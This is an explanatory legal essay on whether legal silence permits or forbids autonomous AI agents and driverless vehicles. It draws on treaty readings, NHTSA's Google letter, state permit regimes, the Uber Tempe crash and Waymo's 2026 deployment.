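# When the law says nothing about autonomous AI agents: default allow and default deny compared

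## What does it mean for the law to be silent about an AI agent?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions toward a goal, such as buying, booking or changing files, with little human input at each step. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent goes on to act through a web browser, an email account or a company's accounting program, usually with extra software that connects the model to those tools. Legal scholar Kolt (2026) treats OpenAI's Operator as the turning point. Operator, released in January 2025, used a browser much as a person would.

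Suppose the owner of a small joinery tells an agent to pay the firm's invoices while keeping enough money in the account each month to cover wages. The owner gives it access to the inbox, the bookkeeping software and the bank account. The agent checks each bill against the order, fetches a missing document from a supplier's website, works out which bill can wait, and sends the money. Nobody told it to take those steps in that order. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between goal autonomy, which only the human user has, and solution autonomy, which the user hands to the agent. Solution autonomy makes the agent useful, but it also makes its behaviour hard to predict. The agent might pay a forged invoice, or pay a genuine one twice, before the owner has looked at it.

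Something like this has already happened on a small scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Over a month, the agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and lost money. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

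Autonomy comes in degrees. If the joinery's agent only prepares payments and the owner approves each one, it is closer to a bookkeeping program than to a bookkeeper. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) therefore sorts agents into five levels and proposes that liability move from the user toward the developer as the user's control shrinks.

The law is silent about an activity when nobody wrote a rule with that activity in mind, but existing rules can still apply to it. Legislatures wrote most of the rules on payments, signatures and websites before anyone could buy an autonomous AI agent. EU law has no harmonised definition of an AI agent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law*, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before agents were in wide use. Yet most agents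 still meet the Act's definition of an "AI system", according to Gardhouse and colleagues. In the United States, Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) describes general laws that apply to the people and companies behind an agent, along with a California statute that stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* (2021) gives the example of an imaginary "thingamabob", whose inventor must still obey commercial law when selling it and pay damages after hitting someone with it.

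So the joinery's owner is still subject to the law. The law's silence leaves open whether the owner may use the agent at all without first asking for permission.

### Default allow and default deny

Under default allow, an activity that no rule addresses may go ahead until someone restricts it, while under default deny it must wait until someone authorises it.

The terms "default allow" and "default deny" come from network security. Under a control from the US standards agency NIST, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, administrators block all traffic except the connections they have approved. A firewall can apply that policy mechanically because a connection is either on the approved list or not. But people argue about whether existing law covers a new machine, and courts and agencies have their own rules for settling the argument.

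Crootof and Ard describe a "permissive" and a "precautionary" approach, and they emphasize who has to make the case under each. If the default is allow, a supplier who lost money to a misdirected payment, or an official acting for such suppliers, has to argue for restricting AI agents that pay invoices. If the default is deny, the maker has to show that the agent pays the right people. Advocates of default allow describe it in the same terms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which defends what the writer Adam Thierer named "permissionless innovation", calls the principle "a jurisprudential allocation of burdens" and denies that it is opposition to law itself.

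Crootof and Ard argue that weighing costs and benefits case by case does not avoid the choice between default allow and default deny, because the weighing takes time and the agent is either paying invoices in the meantime or not. A regulator who allows everything until the study is finished has adopted default allow, even if the regulator calls it something else. This seems right, and it means that every legal system has some default for new things, even if no official chose it.

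### Four situations that go by the name of silence

Sometimes no rule covers the activity. Crootof and Ard's example is the home-made gun. US federal gun control regulated the sale and transfer of firearms and licensed people who made them for sale, since hardly anyone could make a working gun at home. When 3D printers arrived, people who printed guns for private use fell outside the scheme. Such pure cases are less common than talk of law "falling behind" suggests. For the joinery, the closest example is probably the agent's choice to pay the timber merchant on Tuesday and the electrician on Friday, which no legislature is likely to have thought about.

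More often a rule does exist, but its drafters took for granted that a human would be doing the thing. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic requires every vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times. Smith, in *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, a study of how governments have handled that sentence, sets out three readings of it:

- only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate is a driver, so at least some automated cars break the rule;
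- a human who picks the destination or can order the car to stop is driver enough;
- the treaty's authors never contemplated automated driving, so the requirement does not apply to it.

One sentence thus yields a prohibition, a conditional permission and a gap. Shipping has the same problem with the international collision rules, under which a ship must keep a lookout and whoever is navigating is expected to recognise sounds, lights and shapes. In May 2026, delegates at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body, approved a safety code for autonomous ships that keeps those rules and adds a duty to monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation". The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) notes that most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret a sound signal or a radio hail. The code is only a guideline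 for now.

A legal term that presupposes a human might keep a driverless car off the road, but it might also free a shipowner from a duty. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, observes that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats marine pollution as an act by humans. If an autonomous ship spills oil with no human involved, the spill might not count as "pollution" under that definition, although states would still have a general duty to prevent pollution from vessels. Now suppose a rule requires a director to "approve" every payment over some sum, and in January the joinery's owner tells the agent to pay whatever comes in. A strict reader would say the owner has not approved a payment made in June, while a relaxed one would say the January instruction was the approval.

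In a third situation, the law seems silent about a new thing but already covers it. Some statutes forbid a whole category of activity without permission, and define the category broadly enough to cover new things as soon as they appear. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration must see evidence that a new drug is safe before a company may market it, even if Congress never foresaw that particular drug. Much then depends on classification, the decision whether a new thing falls under an existing legal category. An agent that pays its owner's bills from the owner's account may not require a license, but if its maker began to hold customers' money before paying their bills, a law that licenses money-transfer businesses might well apply.

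Finally, lawmakers may have left the choice to a private owner. The joinery's agent needs a document from the timber merchant's website, and the merchant's terms of use forbid automated visitors. No official has allowed or forbidden the agent, and in practice the merchant decides whether it gets in. How far the merchant's refusal legally binds the agent's user is a separate, contested question. The discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would change who decides in some cases. It describes a "custodial user agent", software that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large online platform for them, within documented limits and with the right to withdraw the authority. As Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* explains, platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers would have to keep an interface open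 to such agents. A timber merchant would have far fewer, so it could still refuse the agent under the bill.

People who say the law is silent usually have a motive for saying so. Crootof and Ard note that companies have reason to describe a product as outside an existing regime because they may escape its duties, and that reformers have reason to do the same because a gap supports the case for new law. It helps to ask which of these four situations someone means when they say that no law governs AI agents.

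### Permission beforehand, penalties afterwards

Ex ante approval is permission that a company must obtain before it deploys a product. Ex post enforcement happens after deployment and includes recalls, fines, lawsuits and orders to withdraw the product. Default deny relies on ex ante approval, because without a way to get permission it would be a ban. Default allow relies on ex post enforcement. The pairing isn't strict, since a jurisdiction that starts from default allow can still require approval for a specific activity.

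By 2013 Nevada had passed a law on automated cars, while a similar bill in neighbouring Arizona had failed. Newspapers reported that Nevada had "legalised" the technology. Smith (2013), in *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States*, argued that such cars were probably already lawful in both states, and that Nevada had made its rules stricter than Arizona's by requiring special registration of the vehicle and its operator.

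Most real regimes mix default allow and default deny, often by stage, so calling a whole regime "allow" or "deny" without naming the stage gives readers little information. A government might let a company test on its own land without asking permission, require approval before sale, and leave daily use to the police and the courts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for self-driving vehicles to be certified before they are used on the road. Once a car is driving itself, the company behind the system, rather than the person in the seat, is responsible for how it drives.

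AI agents make both methods harder to apply. Ex post enforcement developed for people who make a decision and answer for it later. Smith observes that automated driving shifts many of those decisions to designers, who make them long before any crash. An invoice agent does the same with a bookkeeper's decisions. Reed and colleagues go further and argue that judging conduct after the event stops working as a way to manage risk, because the firm that must answer for the agent could neither foresee nor control what it did. This supports checking agents beforehand. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks appear only when a model is running with particular tools in a particular setting, so no inspection before release can find them all. The joinery's agent, for example, may behave well until someone connects it to a new bank.

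### What one would measure, and how far to trust it

Whether a default served people well depends on the outcome one looks at. One such outcome is safety evidence, meaning what outsiders can learn about how often and how badly a system fails. This requires exposure data, a record of how much people used the system, as well as a count of failures. Three misdirected payments in a year would be alarming if the agent handled fifty invoices but rather impressive if it handled fifty thousand. Defenders of default allow say that only real use produces such evidence. Crootof and Ard doubt that real use is the only source, since a regulator who withholds permission can require controlled studies and make developers hand over their data.

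Speed of deployment is how quickly a working product comes into ordinary use, and delay can also harm people. Longer testing of a cancer drug may spare some patients a lethal side effect while others die waiting for the drug. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a registry of AI agents, lists among the risks that a government may register agents too late, after many have acted with no record of who authorised them, or require licences so early that developers move elsewhere.

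Regulatory leverage is a regulator's practical ability to make a company disclose, change or stop. A power that exists on paper may be useless once a million firms rely on the product. Health researchers recognised the danger of lead in petrol in the 1920s, and the industry then held off regulation for more than fifty years. Crootof and Ard explain this by noting that the companies that profit from a product are few and motivated, while the people it harms are many and each lose a little. A mistaken permission therefore often lacks the determined opponents that a mistaken ban has. This argument is good, but it is weaker when the people who lose from a ban are also scattered, as patients waiting for an unapproved drug usually are.

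Evidence on legal defaults comes from natural experiments, in which two places or industries met much the same technology under different rules, as Nevada and Arizona did, because nobody can run a proper trial. There are few such cases, and the places differ in more than their default. In Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, Smith remarks that a state that favours automated driving may well find that its laws already allow it, while a resistant state will probably find the opposite. If cars then spread faster in the first state, its favourable attitude may explain both the legal reading and the faster spread. Smith sees a similar pattern among the treaty's members: the strict reading of "driver" is more likely to appeal to civil-law countries that have written the convention into their own traffic codes. Governments also tend to require prior permission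 for the things they fear most, which can make default deny appear to be associated with danger.

The cases also affect one another. A company can log driverless miles in Arizona and show the record to officials in Nevada, so the stricter state may get evidence that its own rules would not have produced. And a driverless car does one job, whereas the agent that pays the joinery's invoices this month could book its owner's flights the next. Such comparisons can refute a claim that some result never happens under a given default, but they are much less useful for estimating how large an effect the default had.

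## What decides whether legal silence means yes or no?

Whether the law's silence permits a new machine depends first on who wants to use it. Private people and companies may generally do whatever no law forbids. The usual English authority is *Malone v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1979), in which the judge, Robert Megarry, called England a country where "everything is permitted except what is expressly forbidden". Lawyers call the freedom that remains "residual liberty". Nobody has to grant it, so the joinery's owner needs no statute authorising invoice-paying agents before switching one on.

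The opposite rule applies to public bodies, which may do only what some law empowers them to do. In the classic case, *Entick v Carrington* (1765), the king's messengers had broken into the writer John Entick's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant. The chief justice, Lord Camden, reasoned that if the law allowed such warrants, it would "be found in our books", and he found nothing there. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some.

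Regulators are public bodies, so they need legal authority to act. When no statute covers a new technology, companies are free to use it and regulators have no power to stop them, so the result is default allow.

The line between the two rules is less clear than this suggests. *Malone* itself concerned a telephone tap that the police had arranged on a suspect. Megarry applied the private citizen's rule to the state, holding that the tapping needed no statute because it broke no law. The European Court of Human Rights found against Britain in 1984, and Parliament passed a statute on telephone tapping the next year. A council that plans to let an AI agent decide benefit claims would be unwise to rely on *Malone*.

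### How the presumption flips, and what softens it

For private parties, legal silence changes from yes to no under a closed licensing regime, which forbids a whole category of activity without permission, as the law on new drugs does. Driving, medicine and flying work the same way, so the argument about a new machine is over whether it falls into a licensed category. American aviation regulators, for example, brought small drones under such a regime by reading "aircraft" to include them.

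Classification can also leave a new thing outside an existing law. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court considered whether a stolen aeroplane was a "motor vehicle". The theft statute listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and any other self-propelled vehicle "not designed for running on rails". Read literally, that covers an aeroplane. Justice Holmes held that it did not, because in everyday speech "vehicle" brings to mind something that moves on land, and people deserve fair warning, in ordinary language, of what the law will punish. Congress later added aircraft to the statute.

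*McBoyle* is a well-known application of the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule makes silence lean towards "yes", since a prosecutor cannot stretch an old offence to cover a new machine. However, courts turn to it only when the usual methods of reading a statute leave them in doubt, and it gives little help to a company that wants a regulator's certificate. The rule may matter in Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, because the suit rests partly on a hacking statute.

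Some rules assume that a human is acting, such as those requiring a driver to hold a licence. If a computer drives, one lawyer can argue that the car is on the road without a licensed driver, which is an offence, and another that nobody is "driving" in the statute's sense. A court cannot settle this by asking what the drafters intended, because they had no intention about computer drivers.

Officials can soften a rule without changing it. An agency may write an interpretive letter, which gives its view of how a rule applies to a product that a company has described. It may also use its enforcement discretion and choose not to apply the rule. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the US Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs that it had never approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts will ordinarily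 not review such a refusal. However, a company that relies on enforcement discretion has no right to keep operating that way. The next official may decide differently, and an injured person can usually sue whatever the agency decides.

### Why automated cars were "probably" legal

Smith applied this whole procedure to automated driving in a 2012 working paper and an updated 2014 law review article. He considered computer control of steering, braking and accelerating without real-time human input, and started from the principle that everything is permitted unless prohibited. A *New York Times* opinion piece had declared driverless cars "illegal in all 50 states". Smith thought such statements rested on assumption, looked for a prohibition, and found no law that banned automated driving outright.

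Smith's conclusion depends heavily on starting from default allow. Someone who started from default deny could accept all of Smith's findings and still conclude that the cars were illegal, because most states had no law authorising them.

The most serious obstacle was the Geneva Convention's requirement that a vehicle have a driver "able to control" it. Governments wrote the treaty at a time when American motorists shipped their cars to Europe and met people driving horses, pack animals and livestock there. In the United States the treaty ranks with an act of Congress, so if it banned automated cars, Nevada could not have legalised them. Smith argued that the test cars of the day met the requirement because a human could start them, stop them and take over at any point. Smith also argued that a car with nobody behind the wheel can still count as under control, provided its driving is no more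 dangerous, careless or unlawful than a human's. On this view it does not matter whether the car's legal driver is a person, a computer or a company.

That last step is weaker than the one before it because it turns a requirement about someone's ability into a requirement about results. A judge who asked who was "able to control" an empty car might not accept it. Smith expected the technology to affect how the treaty was read far more than the treaty would affect the technology.

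The second layer was the federal safety standards for new vehicles, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. Smith found that they did not generally prohibit automated cars or burden them in particular, except possibly for a rule on emergency flashers.

State vehicle codes, the third layer, were less clear, because they assume licensed human drivers who use their judgment. New York told drivers to keep one hand on the wheel. The District of Columbia required "full time and attention", and Smith noted that the automated vehicle act its council had just passed would leave that rule in place. Platoons, in which vehicles travel in a tight line, might violate rules on following distance. Many more codes tell drivers to be reasonable, prudent and safe, and it was unclear how, or to whom, those words applied when software was driving. These doubts also arose in the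 states that had passed laws on automated vehicles.

One objection to Smith's premise is that driving on public roads already requires a licence, so the law's silence may long have meant that a computer, which holds no licence, may not drive. Smith's conclusion survives this objection as long as a licensed human sits in the car or sets it going, because that person can count as the driver, but it is much weaker when the car is empty. A Texas statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Operator of Automated Motor Vehicle*, removes the problem there by requiring no licensed human operator while a vehicle's automated driving system is engaged.

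So "probably" was a prediction about how judges, police officers and agencies would interpret old laws. Smith conceded that a state statute helps, since "definitely legal" sounds very different from "probably legal", but also warned that conduct no statute forbids can still be negligent in a civil suit. In the interview that Stanford CIS republished, Smith advised supportive states to audit existing law before deciding what to change. According to *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles* (Hubbard and Starger, 2025), most states had still done nothing of their own to prepare for automated vehicles, and the minority that acted had passed inconsistent reforms. In much of the country, then, whether automated driving is legal still depends on how a code written for human drivers is read.

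### Changing the treaty instead of reading it

Most European countries belong to a later treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which contains similar language about drivers and does not bind the United States. An amendment that took effect in 2016 accepts systems that influence how a vehicle is driven if they meet international technical regulations or if the driver can override them or switch them off, but it still requires a human driver in the car. A second amendment, in force since 2022, treats the driver requirement as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with a country's technical regulations and its legislation on operating such vehicles, but only within that country.

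The amendment gives a firmer but narrower permission than the one Smith finds in the Geneva text. If a country has no rules on automated driving, the system arguably has nothing to comply with, so the old requirement for a driver still applies and silence in national law means "no".

Germany legislated before the second amendment took effect. A 2021 statute admitted driverless vehicles to approved operating areas on condition that a human "technical supervisor" could deactivate them remotely. The law still required a person "able to control" the vehicle, but that person no longer had to be inside it.

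### A master ashore

The legal text is harder to work with in shipping. Rule 5 of the collision regulations requires a lookout by "sight and hearing", and a crewless ship has nobody aboard to see or hear. The rule can be read as requiring human eyes and ears, or as requiring the information they supply, whichever sensor collects it. Supporters of the second reading can point out that the rule also calls for "all available means", which is why crews use radar. But the rule requires those means in addition to sight and hearing, and on the strict reading a camera doesn't count as sight.

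IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), which delegates approved in May, does not change that wording and gives autonomous cargo ships no privilege over conventional vessels. Its drafters acknowledged that earlier shipping rules assumed a minimum crew on board, and responded by requiring prior approval, from preliminary design through testing to a certificate. A government can also issue a provisional certificate for trials, limited to a set period and area.

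They also kept a human in charge. Maritime lawyers had pressed for this since the IMO began reviewing its rules in 2017, according to Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping*. Exactly one master is responsible for the ship at any moment, and if nobody is on board, that master may work from a remote operations centre on land. Neves da Luz's *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* describes this as the same office in a different place. The master must also be able to intervene, according to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026). For watchkeeping purposes, a government may treat the remote centre as a location "directly associated" with the ship's bridge, and so as an extension of the ship.

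IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records an objection to this clause, that governments should wait for operating experience before deciding whether a remote centre can count as part of the bridge, but the working group kept it. Friedman makes the more basic objection that the code defines an autonomous function as one that needs no human intervention, yet requires human oversight and control. This makes it doubtful whether any function could be fully autonomous in practice.

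The voluntary code took effect on 1 July 2026. The IMO aims to adopt a binding version in 2030 that would enter into force in 2032, but it reports that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. Governments are supposed to gather operating experience in the meantime. The working group ran out of time to design that phase, and the committee put it on the agenda for its December 2026 session. Until a binding code exists, a government that ignores the voluntary one has only Rule 5, which can be read in two ways.

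### The steering wheel and the brake pedal

Google's proposed car was much harder to fit within the American car standards than Smith's research vehicles had been. In November 2015 the company asked NHTSA how it could certify a car with no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, in which a computer would do all the driving and the passengers could not override it. The regulations defined "driver" as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system", and Google's car would have no such occupant. The company suggested that the agency could treat the word as meaningless for this car or apply it to the computer. For some rules, the agency could also treat the left front seat as the driver's position, whoever sat there.

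NHTSA (2016) treated the computer as the driver. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, it makes more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving". Nevada had instead treated the person who told a self-driving car to drive as its driver, according to the trade publication Insurance & Technology. That person could send text messages on the way but could not be drunk, even while sitting in a bar as the car parked itself. The two answers are compatible because NHTSA was deciding where a manufacturer must put the controls, while Nevada was deciding whom to hold responsible.

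Google won the argument over "driver", but its car still did not meet other federal requirements. The brake standard required that the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control", and NHTSA noted that the computer had no feet or hands. Google argued that its system could brake just as well electronically. The agency replied that this did not overcome the plain language of the standard. It gave the same answer on the headlamp switch, which had to work by a movement of the driver's hand or foot, and on the turn signal, which a person had to be able to cancel manually.

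In the letter, NHTSA acknowledged that an interpretation can clarify a term but cannot contradict a clear requirement, even if the agency thinks the result would be good policy. Changing the brake standard would take a formal rulemaking, which NHTSA said may be too slow to be the first tool for fast-changing technology. In the interim, Google faced default deny on the brake pedal, though NHTSA invited it to petition for exemptions, for which it would have to show that its features were as safe as those the standards required.

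Other standards caused trouble because NHTSA had no way to test them. Certain warning lights must be visible to the driver, and once the computer was the driver, the agency had no procedure for testing whether they were "visible" to it. NHTSA therefore said it could not conclude that the car complied, because it cannot enforce a standard it has no way to test. That reason is fair up to a point, but it fits poorly with self-certification, under which the manufacturer vouches for its own vehicle and the agency checks afterwards. The missing test counted against Google, so in practice the answer was no.

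NHTSA agreed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel, so it read that silence as permission to omit one. In the same letter, it reached the opposite conclusion about the car's brakes, because the brake standard required a foot control.

This makes it hard to say that the United States has a default for driverless cars. Smith's conclusion that the law probably allowed a computer to drive is compatible with NHTSA's conclusion that Google's design would fail the brake standard, because a car can drive itself and still have pedals. NHTSA remarked that Google's design decisions created the uncertainty. A company could run its software in an ordinary car in Arizona without a special permit, but still need an exemption or a new federal rule to sell the same software in a car with no brake pedal.

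## How did American states with different defaults treat the first driverless cars?

American states write their own traffic codes, so the rules for the same driverless car could differ from state to state. Nevada and California required permission for driverless cars, which were probably already lawful there. Arizona required no special permit. New York had an old rule about steering wheels that effectively banned cars with no one inside. This comparison is the closest thing to a natural experiment on legal defaults for an autonomous machine, because federal standards for how manufacturers build cars applied in all four states.

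### Permission for something nobody had forbidden

In 2011, Nevada became the first state to authorise autonomous vehicles, according to the *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Smith observes that Nevada had actually made its rules stricter than Arizona's. This is even clearer in California's case, because its legislators said so in their statute.

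California's *SB 1298* (2012) opens with a finding that the state "presently does not prohibit or specifically regulate" autonomous vehicles. It adds that companies had driven them safely on the state's public roads in recent years, and that the state wanted to avoid interrupting this work. The act then reversed the default by barring anyone from operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads, except for testing, until the Department of Motor Vehicles had approved an application from its manufacturer.

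For testing, the company had to carry $5 million of insurance and have a licensed driver in the driver's seat, watching the system and able to take over at once. For ordinary use, it had to certify, among other things, that the car would alert its operator to a failure and could stop by itself if the operator did nothing. The car also had to keep its sensor data from the 30 seconds before any collision. If the department was satisfied that the cars were safe and met its regulations, the act required it to approve the application. For cars with nobody inside, the department could add requirements and had to notify the legislature, and its approval could not take effect until 180 days after the company applied.

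Companies were already testing autonomous cars, and the act did not "limit or expand the existing authority" to operate them until 120 days after the department adopted its regulations. The act does not specify the source of that authority, but since no statute had granted it, it can only have been the ordinary freedom to do what the law does not forbid. The department adopted its first testing rules in September 2014 and added rules for cars without a driver in April 2018.

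### What a governor could do alone

An Arizona bill introduced in January 2013 would have defined autonomous vehicles and relieved manufacturers of liability when someone else fitted the technology to their cars. It failed, leaving the legal status of automated cars unchanged. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey signed an executive order telling state agencies to take "any necessary steps to support" the testing and operation of self-driving vehicles. The order called for licensed operators, proof of insurance, and someone, inside the car or elsewhere, who could direct it if it needed help, but companies did not have to apply for anything.

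A second order, on 1 March 2018, required companies running cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, and that the cars could bring themselves to a reasonably safe stop after a failure. The state's transport department had no process for checking whether these statements were true. Companies that kept a person in the car did not have to send one.

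Ducey could do all this without the legislature because no Arizona statute prevented it. New York's governor could not, because the state's vehicle code required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. The rule does not mention automation, and its drafters presumably had careless motorists in mind. Someone sitting in a self-driving car could comply by resting a hand on the wheel, but an empty car had no one to do so. The rule therefore banned driverless cars, although no legislator had voted for it as such a ban, and lifting it would take a new law.

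### Uber's sixteen cars

On 14 December 2016 Uber launched a self-driving service in San Francisco without a test permit, which twenty other companies had. Within hours California's Department of Motor Vehicles threatened legal action. Thanawala (2016) reported in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads* that Uber promoted the cars as self-driving but argued that they were not "autonomous vehicles" under the statute, because a trained human had to watch them constantly and be ready to take control.

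Uber's argument had some basis in California's statute, which defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator" and excluded driver-assistance systems that lack that ability. But the statute also required a monitoring driver in every test car, so if such a driver's presence took a car outside the definition, the testing rules would have applied to no cars. Uber could still argue that its software was not yet good enough to count as autonomous. However, the Safety Board later found that the system performed all driving tasks on the routes Uber had mapped. The Board placed the system's intended ability at Level 4 on the industry's scale of 0 to 5, where a car drives itself under set conditions without a human watching.

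By operating without a permit, Uber also avoided the duties that came with one. Permit holders had to report every crash and every time a person took control during testing, and the state made the reports public. Waymo, the self-driving company created by Google, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010. In Pittsburgh, where Uber had been running cars since September, nobody required it to release crash information.

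After a week of talks, the department moved to revoke the registrations of 16 cars, saying Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. It invited the company to apply for a permit, and Uber said it did not plan to. The next day Uber put its cars on trucks to Arizona, which, unlike California, did not require a permit to test them. A spokesperson said the company was "excited to have the support of Governor Ducey". Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, notes that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona and may have planned the move earlier. Uber would not say whether it had.

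### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 350 feet away. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless the object was near a crosswalk. It switched between classifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and lost track of her previous path each time.

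The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to suppress braking for a second at such moments and rely on the human operator, to avoid violent stops after false alarms. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

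NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also lists several contributing factors. Uber had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. Herzberg, the pedestrian, had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Another factor was the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight" of automated vehicle testing.

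The operator had made the same trip 73 times without trouble. In the three minutes before the crash, she glanced at the phone 23 times. Uber banned phone use at the wheel and filmed its operators, but it rarely reviewed the footage. In October 2017 it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager.

Arizona's Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, set up by Ducey's 2015 order, met only twice. One of its representatives told investigators that many laws in other states "stifled innovation" without making testing much safer, and that the committee saw no need to act while companies obeyed the order and existing statutes. Neither the committee nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test vehicles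 had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Most were minor, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane, and another hit a parked vehicle after its safety driver took over to avoid a head-on collision.

Eight days after Herzberg's death, Ducey directed the transport department to suspend Uber's testing. METRO Magazine reported that Uber closed its Arizona operation two months after the crash and planned to continue limited testing in Pittsburgh and two cities in California, the state whose permit it had refused. Arizona's suspension applied only to Uber. When the Safety Board issued its report in November 2019, any other developer could still test there as Uber had, with one operator in the car and no application.

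A permit requirement might not have saved Herzberg. The Safety Board recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and that experts review the applications. This would at least have forced Uber to write the safety plan it lacked. But an official reading Uber's application would also have found a three-week training course, a ban on phones and a camera in every car. The failure was that nobody watched the footage, and officials would have discovered this only by asking for evidence of how the rules worked in practice. Like Arizona, California did not require a second operator. The Safety Board conceded that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's testing rules improved safety.

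Pennsylvania's approach fell between default allow and default deny. The state had no guidance for testers when Uber began driving in Pittsburgh. It published some in July 2018, and officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. A company testing at more than 25 miles an hour had to put a second person in the front seat or give its single operator enhanced training. Applying for the permit was voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied, and officials asked each of them for further documents or clarification before approving the application. Officials said the companies wanted the state's stamp of approval. A state can apparently get much of the benefit of an application process without reversing its default, as long as companies care what it thinks of them, which Uber did not in San Francisco in 2016.

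### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

Waymo now dominates the robotaxi business. By June 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). In September it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it announced nearly 250 square miles of additional coverage across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Tesla launched a driverless service in six Texas and Florida cities in September with its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel. Federal regulators had earlier found that Google's 2016 design could not meet the brake standard, but by July 2026 they had approved some robotaxis without steering wheels. Robotaxis without brake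 pedals could be next (Associated Press, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*).

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reproduces Bloomberg's estimates:

| Area | Waymo robotaxis, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | more than 1,200 |
| Los Angeles | more than 900 |
| Phoenix | more than 500 |
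| Austin | more than 300 |
| Atlanta | more than 200 |
| Miami | more than 200 |
| Nashville | more than 100 |
| Dallas | 100 |

The remaining cities had a few dozen cars each. By these figures, California has more than half of Waymo's fleet, although it has required a permit for more than a decade. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state data showing that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 357,000 a week. So default deny doesn't always keep driverless cars off the roads. But California is large and rich, and much of the industry grew up there, so companies had unusually strong reasons to put up with its paperwork. By January 2019, the state had issued 62 permits for testing with a person in the car and one, to Waymo, for testing without a person. These figures don't show how much the permit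 requirement delayed companies.

No state in the Northeast, including New York, has a driverless service. New York and California both forbid driverless taxis without authorisation. In California, a department must approve any company's application that meets the conditions. In New York, a company can get permission to test with a person at the wheel, but it cannot run a taxi without a driver until the legislature allows it.

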